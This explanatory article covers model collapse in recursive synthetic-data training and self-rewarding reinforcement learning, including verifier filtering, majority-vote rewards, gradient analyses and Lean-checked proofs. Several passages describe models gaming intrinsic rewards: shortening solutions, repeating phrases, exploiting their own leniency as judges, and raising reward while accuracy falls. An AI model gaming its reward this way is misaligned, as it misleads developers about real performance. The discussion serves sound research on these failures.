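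Suppose a chatbot gives cautious answers 90% of the time and confident ones 10%. It writes two answers to each question, raters keep a confident one if there is one, and the chatbot is retrained on the answers they keep. A cautious answer survives only if both are cautious, so each round squares the cautious share, which falls to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19%, 3% and 0.1%. If the facts support caution on most of these questions, six rounds of human selection have made the chatbot worse. The raters' preferences come from outside the model, but they are information about what people like, not about whether the answers are correct.

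Also, a verifier can do harm even if it is accurate on all the data it has seen. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider hospitals and banks that can't share their records. Each one filters synthetic data by its similarity to the institution's own small set of real cases. Qiao and colleagues prove that the model's average then moves to the local target and its variance shrinks to zero, even if every generation keeps all earlier data.

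Accumulating data without selection preserved nearly all the variance when the batches were large. Suppose instead that a hospital keeps only the half of each batch that is closest to its average patient, and that this average happens to be exactly right for the whole country. The middle half of a bell curve has only 14% of the full variance. When the pool holds ten batches, its variance is down to about 15% of the original, and at 100 batches it is about 2%. The first batch of real records is still in the pool, but it makes up only a hundredth of it. The variance falls roughly as

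1 / t^0.86,

which is a case of the power law that Qiao and colleagues derive. The exponent depends on how strict the selection is.

This is consistent with the fixed-window result, where the model didn't collapse to a point, because the two filters hold different things constant. In the theory of Yi and colleagues, the window stays the same and the model already has the right amount of noise. Here the hospital keeps a fixed share of the output, so the window narrows as the output becomes more uniform, and the model has to learn its spread from the output that passes.

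A verifier with a complete picture of the population would remove the problem in theory, but no single hospital has that picture. Qiao and colleagues combine statistical references from several institutions without exchanging records. This reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments, and they describe it as an initial mitigation.

### Filtering by the model's own confidence

The useful verifiers described so far all had access to something the generator lacked. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead have the model filter its outputs by its own confidence scores, with no external validation. They prove that this alone can prevent collapse, even when all the training data are synthetic.

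The model computes these scores from its own parameters, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot add any information about the facts. Any guarantee must therefore come from the first model or the assumptions, most likely from a link between confidence and correctness. If right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, φ is greater than ψ and the filter helps. But that link must itself be either learned from real data or assumed. If most of the model's sources put the two towns 95 km apart, the wrong distance will get a high score and pass in every round.

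Self-verification can then preserve what a model has learned and perhaps make better use of it. Fu and colleagues therefore describe conditions for stability without a loss of performance, a more modest goal than the improvement in the digits experiment. In the eigenvalue experiment, choosing the most probable of 50 candidates did slightly worse than generating a single answer, so the link between probability and correctness may be missing.

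Another remedy uses confidence in the opposite way. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes a training loss called truncated cross-entropy, which ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence. Models trained with it reportedly tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. This loss guards against narrowing, whereas self-verification keeps confident outputs to guard against errors, so the two methods probably address different kinds of collapse. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* also notes that such studies measure collapse but not how the remedies affect the model's confidence. That effect matters because self-verification would stop working if repeated training weakened the link between confidence and correctness.

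### Who checks the verifier

Most verifiers are themselves models, so they also need something to keep them accurate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that training a model to produce better answers did not make it correspondingly better at checking them, even on the same task. When the same parameters are trained for both jobs, the verifier can also start approving almost everything. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), this kind of training without safeguards lowered a model's score on an instruction-following test by about 19 points in 400 steps.

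Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a verifier to work without the reference solution by imitating a copy of the same model that can see it. Although the method is called "self-trained", it relies on outside information from the reference solutions, and the verifier will learn any errors they contain.

An auditor can test a verifier by determining which outputs in a sample are actually correct. The sample has to include rejected outputs as well as accepted ones, because accepted outputs alone don't show how many right answers the verifier rejected. With 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones, the auditor can estimate φ and ψ with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points each.

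Auditing a verifier reduces the amount of real data needed when the verifier is used for many questions, but it may not for a single question. Noticing that the verifier centred on 1.2 is off by 0.2 would take about 100 real readings, and the average of those readings would already give the answer to within about 0.1. Lean, the proof checker that AlphaProof used, is the best case for reuse because the same small set of logical rules applies to every theorem. But Lean can't check whether a person has correctly translated the intended problem into formal language.

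An audit of a verifier also goes out of date as the generator changes. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, half because of arithmetic slips and half because of a false assumption. The verifier accepts every right answer, but it also accepts 10% of the slips and 90% of the answers with the false assumption. An audit would find that it accepts 50% of wrong answers. If the next model reproduces the accepted mixture, about 11% of its answers are wrong, and nine in ten of those errors come from the false assumption. The same verifier now accepts 82% of wrong answers. With repeated selection, more of the remaining errors are ones the verifier misses, so the auditor has to keep drawing new samples.

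If every verifier had to be checked by another model, the checking would never end. In chess and formal proof, it stops at rules people have set. For measurements, it can stop at a physical event. Someone could put the station's thermometer in melting ice, where it would show 2 °C instead of 0 °C. They could then take a reading in boiling water, corrected for air pressure, to check whether the error is the same across the scale.

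## Models that reward themselves

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the matching solutions more probable. The known answer gives developers a fixed standard because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. For other tasks, the reward can come from running code against tests or running a proof through a proof checker.

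Someone has to supply those answers and tests, which is expensive and gets harder as models approach the limits of what experts know. Researchers have therefore tried intrinsic rewards, which are calculated from the model's own output. In majority voting, the model solves the same problem perhaps 16 times, and every solution that ends in the most common answer earns a reward. Other methods reward solutions that the model assigned a high probability.

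A vote among a model's own answers comes out the same whether or not the winning answer is right, so it isn't grounding feedback. Voting might still help a model make better use of the mathematical ability it already has. The wording of a mathematics problem determines its answer, just as the rules of chess determine who has won, so the model may lack only a reliable way to work it out. The distance between two towns can't be worked out from the question alone, so a vote on it can only reflect what the training text repeated.

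### How voting sharpens a model

If β is the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the current model, the best response to a reward of 1 is to multiply the odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/β). An answer with probability p then gets the new probability

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose β is 1 and 60% of a model's solutions to a problem end in the same wrong answer, while the other 40% are right. The odds of the wrong answer start at 1.5, and each update multiplies them by about 2.72. Its probability rises from 60% to 80% after one update and 92% after two, while the probability of the right answer falls from 40% to 8%. If the 60% had been right, the same two updates would have raised the model's accuracy on the problem from 60% to 92%.

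He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this sharpening. They prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and training keeps raising its share. The solutions that lead to this answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, so in this idealised process the model finds no new way to solve the problem. The theorem's rate of convergence assumes that each step makes the full update in the formula. Actual training makes only part of that update each time, so it would converge more slowly.

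The same answer will keep winning only if the vote includes enough solutions. With eight solutions, the right answer in the example would win the first vote about 29% of the time, counting half of the ties as wins. If training then made the full update, the right answer would become the model's most common answer and probably remain so. Smaller updates average over many votes, which makes this change less likely.

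Sharpening can raise a model's accuracy on a set of problems only to the share of problems where its most common answer is already right. Suppose that on 600 of 1,000 problems, 60% of the model's solutions reach the right answer. On the other 400, 40% do, and the remaining 60% all reach the same wrong answer. One solution per problem would be right 52% of the time on average. After complete sharpening, the model would always give its most common answer and would be right 60% of the time. It would have learned to produce in one attempt what it could previously have found by voting over many.

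### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and the other for matching the most common answer among its own attempts. On three sets of competition problems, the second copy initially matched or outperformed the first. Later its accuracy fell, even as its reward kept rising.

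The researchers varied four training settings across five intrinsic rewards, and the models eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model declined after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. The vote doesn't reveal this decline, because agreement looks the same whether a model is improving or failing. A developer could notice it and stop training in time by testing the model on a few hundred other problems with known correct answers.

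The five rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly under majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards word probabilities that are far from uniform. A third reward is the probability of the whole solution, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution scores 0.35 and a 100-token solution scores 0.00003. The model therefore learned to write very short solutions. The other two rewards, based on low average uncertainty, led to repetition, because a phrase that has already occurred several times is easy to predict.

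To see the effect on individual problems, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with one of the uncertainty rewards. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers picked six problems on which the rewarded solution was usually wrong and trained the model on each separately. The model then solved two other problems it had been getting wrong. However, these were the two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually favourable cases.

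Majority voting stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 training problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems moved the model about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as training on 512. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorised answers to a few problems without changing how it handled others. In a harsher test, they trained on 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all of them, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved.

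This makes voting more useful for adapting a model to a small set of test questions than for large-scale training. On 40 competition problems, the model's accuracy rose and then held steady. Its accuracy on a second competition also improved.

How soon the collapse comes depends on the model. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which the accuracy of the vote-based rewards falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, this step ranged from 14 to 195, and the models that collapsed later also gained more from training on true answers. Finding the collapse steps took about a fifth of the computation of full training.

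This test needs true answers, although they present it as one that doesn't. The training doesn't need them, but reward accuracy, as they define it, compares the vote's rewards with those the true answers would give. Someone without any answers would have to detect the collapse another way. Seven models are also too few to establish how well the measure works in general.

### Rewards from outside the model

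He and colleagues divide rewards that need no human labels into intrinsic and external ones. One kind of external reward uses existing text, for example by rewarding a model when its reasoning leads it to predict the next word of a web page correctly. This reward tracks the facts only as closely as the page does. The other kind uses tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, finding the integral of a function can be hard, but a program can test a proposed one numerically at a few points.

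Their own early evidence comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 34 from 4, 6 and 10 as 4 × 6 + 10. The model wrote solutions and then judged them itself. At around step 200 its judgements became less accurate as it exploited its leniency as a judge, but their accuracy recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. In a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

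They describe this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a solution is right. But the model did the arithmetic, so a systematic mistake in its multiplication could affect both its solution and its check of that solution. A calculator would not make that mistake. The experiment supports the claim that checking can be easier than solving more strongly than it supports any claim about rewards independent of the model.

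### Wrong votes that cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a wrong majority doesn't always make a model worse, as it would if sharpening were the only effect of training. Wilson, Huang and Huang argue that the effect of wrong majorities can't be judged one problem at a time, because training adds up the changes from hundreds of problems and applies the total to one set of parameters. The result therefore depends on whether the errors from different problems push the parameters in the same direction.

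They first measured how much training on a problem changes the model's output on that same problem. When 64 to 128 problems contribute to an update, each problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of that change. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems used in the analysis. The update from voting still raised the expected number of right answers on 82% of those 76, because the effect of the other problems outweighed that of the wrong label.

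Next they compared the direction of whole updates. Their method weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 6 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.375, so each right one gets 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. The reward affects the update only through these weights, so the researchers could use the same solutions to calculate both the update that votes would produce and the one that true answers would produce.

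The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Updates from true answers don't agree perfectly when they come from different problems, so Wilson and colleagues split the problems in half and used the agreement between the true-answer updates from the two halves as the benchmark. The last column of the table gives the estimated agreement with an unlimited number of problems.

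| Model | True answers against true answers | Votes against true answers | With unlimited problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The last column is the agreement between votes and true answers divided by the geometric mean of each reward's agreement with itself. For the smallest model, this is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 1.00. A true cosine cannot exceed 1, so the values of 1.01 reflect sampling error. The estimates are less certain for the Llama models, where the 95% intervals extend down to 0.92 and 0.94.

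### Shrinkage and misdirection

Any update from votes can be written as a part along the update from true answers and a part at right angles to it:

G(votes) = (1 − s) G(truth) + E.

The shrinkage s is the fraction of the correct step that the votes fail to deliver, and it acts roughly like a lower learning rate. E is the misdirection. If m is the length of E divided by the length of G(truth), the cosine between the two updates is

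(1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + m²).

For Qwen3-4B-Base at the start of training, s was −0.055 and m was 0.43, which gives a cosine of 0.93 between the update from votes and the correct step. After 20 steps of training on votes, s was 0.02 and m was 0.24. The update's component along the correct step was then 98% of that step's length, and the angle between the two was about 14 degrees.

Misdirection shrinks as the batch grows if the errors are incoherent. Let B be the number of problems, ε the share with a wrong majority, ρ the average cosine between the true-answer updates from different problems, and ρₑ the same average for the errors. If each error is about as large as each true-answer update, then

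m² = ε (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

Suppose the majority is wrong on 40% of problems and ρ is 0.02. If the errors share no direction, m is 0.55 with 16 problems, 0.26 with 256 and 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors are as coherent as the true-answer updates, m never falls below 0.4, and the update stays at least 22 degrees from the correct direction when s is zero. Similarly, averaging many temperature readings reduces an observer's random mistakes but doesn't correct a thermometer that always reads two degrees too warm.

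In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine similarity between true-answer updates was 0.022 for problems where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 for problems where it was wrong. The average between the errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, about what a completely random reward produces.

Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by corrupting true rewards. In one version they flipped some at random, and in the other they flipped about as many by marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the estimated cosine between the corrupted and uncorrupted updates for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

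| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With 30% random flips, a right solution earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The gap between them is 0.4 instead of 1, so the average update is 40% as long but points in the same direction. (The estimate of 1.04 was too noisy for a confidence interval.) The rule, however, teaches the model to prefer short solutions on every problem. At about 30%, this preference outweighs what the model learns about correctness, and the update points slightly away from correctness. Consistent false rules also survived best in Krestnikov's experiments, where models learned from text without rewards.

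Rewards that favoured one kind of solution everywhere, such as confident solutions, also deviated measurably from the true direction, though most deviated far less than the length rule did. A learned reward model reached 0.98.

The main comparison leaves out problems where every sampled solution is wrong. On these problems, checking against true answers gives every solution the same reward and so produces no update, while a vote still rewards the most popular wrong answer. Including them for Qwen3-4B-Base left the estimated cosine with unlimited problems almost unchanged, at 0.985, but raised the misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75. Even incoherent errors therefore do more harm on problems that are too hard for the model, where nobody may have an answer to check against.

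### True answers still end ahead

Although votes gave a good direction at each step, they did not produce as good a model as true answers did. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward on the same problems in the same order and tested it on 500 others. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single solution rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 solutions rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with true answers.

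Voting thus gave about 90% of the gain in the accuracy of single solutions but only about a quarter of the gain in the accuracy of the vote. Sharpening would produce a similar pattern, because it raises the accuracy of single solutions towards that of the vote without changing which answer wins.

It cannot explain everything, though. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66. Resampling alone should change about 7% of the wrong majorities, or roughly five. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others. Only three of the 68 right majorities became wrong.

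The gap between the two runs may come from errors that add up over time. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true-answer updates. Their sum grew slightly faster than the sum of independent errors would. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap, which is consistent with a cause other than noise within a single batch.

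These training runs were short and used one model from the Qwen family, which can improve even with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. Each reward had only two runs, and at step 10 the advantage of true answers was smaller than the variation between runs. The gradient comparison is stronger evidence than the comparison of trained models because it covers five models.

*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found the same ranking in longer training on about 14,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

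| Model | Before training | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3% | 27.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0% | 46.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |

Voting recovered 82% of the gain from true answers for one model and 12% for another, so a good result with one model is weak evidence that voting will work well with another.

Du and colleagues try to recover right answers that lose the vote. They temporarily train a copy of the model to avoid its most probable words, sample again, and choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two samples. An answer with shares of 30% and 40% scores 0.34 and beats one with shares of 60% and 10%, which scores 0.17. This raised the three averages to 31.4%, 47.4% and 50.9%. The method still adds no outside information, and a wrong answer that the model would express in many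 different ways could be common in both samples.

### Collapse through shared parameters

He and colleagues found that training on more problems caused collapse. This would be surprising if training on each problem only made the model more likely to give its majority answer to that problem. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes that training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, moving them towards a common answer.

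In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of plus on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. If p is the current probability of plus and the model votes with three samples, the reward pushes z on average in proportion to

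F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is towards plus when p is above one half and towards minus when it is below. If half the problems lean each way, these pushes cancel in v. Now suppose chance moves v slightly towards plus. While p is between about 21% and 79%, the shift strengthens the push from problems leaning towards plus and weakens the push from the others, so the pushes no longer cancel and v moves further towards plus. When p is outside that range, a small shift dies away.

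Two processes therefore compete. Each problem moves towards its own answer, but with N problems it receives only 1/N of the training, so this takes longer as N grows. Every problem contributes to v, which grows at a speed that does not depend on N. A larger training set gives the shared shift more time to grow before the problems settle. Ding's formula for the critical number of problems is

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀)),

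where δ is the size of the initial chance shift, F₀ the initial push on each problem, and F* the push at the edge of the undecided range.

With λ = 0.1 and an initial preference of 62% on every problem, simulations put the threshold at about 536 problems. Above it, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because all the problems ended with the same answer. Doubling λ would cut the threshold to roughly a quarter. (The value of 536 lies close to the range where He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but this means little, because λ is a setting of the simulation and nobody has measured it in their models.)

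Ding then trained a small transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. It collapsed more often when it was trained on more problems. Another version was designed so that any shift common to all inputs cancelled out, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared shift back, the collapses returned. This is good evidence that a shared shift can cause collapse, at least in a small network.

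Predicting the collapse was harder. The best prediction from the network's initial state was right in 71% of cases, no more often than predicting collapse every time, although it ranked the riskier runs higher. In one condition, where the theory implied almost no danger, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. A bonus for answering plus and minus equally often stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it had learned some other rule unrelated to the sums. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

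### How far the accounts agree

Wilson and colleagues found errors that barely share a direction, while in Ding's account a shared direction comes to dominate. Both can be right, because they concern different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues followed training for 20 steps, less than a fifth of one pass through their problems. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about four passes. A shared error that grows exponentially could be almost invisible at first, and the cosine of 0.03 between errors in different steps might be the start of such an error.

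Wilson and colleagues' formula and Ding's don't necessarily conflict on batch size either. In Wilson and colleagues' formula, a larger batch averages out incoherent errors. In Ding's, a larger batch makes the initial shift smaller but doesn't slow its growth, so the critical number of problems rises only with the logarithm of the batch size.

They differ more on repetition. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, and expect errors to accumulate when a model keeps returning to the same ones. But in experiments by He and colleagues, training on a set of 32 problems stayed stable through 600 passes, while training on larger sets collapsed. Ding's account fits this result better. It holds that the answers to a small set of problems settle quickly, and that once all the solutions to a problem agree, the vote changes the model very little.

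Stability did not correct the votes on those problems. In the test with wrong majorities, the wrong answers won on all 32 problems, so the improvement on other problems would not help someone who needed those 32 answers. Each problem had little influence on itself in any one update, but over hundreds of updates that influence always pushed in the same direction.

A longer experiment could test whether the two accounts are connected. Researchers would record the errors in a language model's updates from the start of training until its accuracy falls. If Ding's mechanism causes the fall, the errors should become more alike beforehand. None of the three papers includes this measurement.

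### Proofs that a computer has checked

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare, which research proofs don't have. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The main alternative is a formal proof that Lean can check.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

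The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two relied, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A Lean version of the argument would have failed to check at the wrong sign, no matter how confident the model was or how often it had repeated the step.

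OpenAI had taken a stricter approach in August, when it released solutions to ten problems by an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model also wrote a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reported that the files did not contain "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. The same model wrote both the argument and its formal version, but this doesn't weaken the check as it would if the model had approved its own work, because Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

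If one of the 2026 manuscripts has a complete Lean proof, readers can therefore skip checking its logical steps and focus on whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Without such a proof, they have to check both, and the only error may be a single wrong sign.
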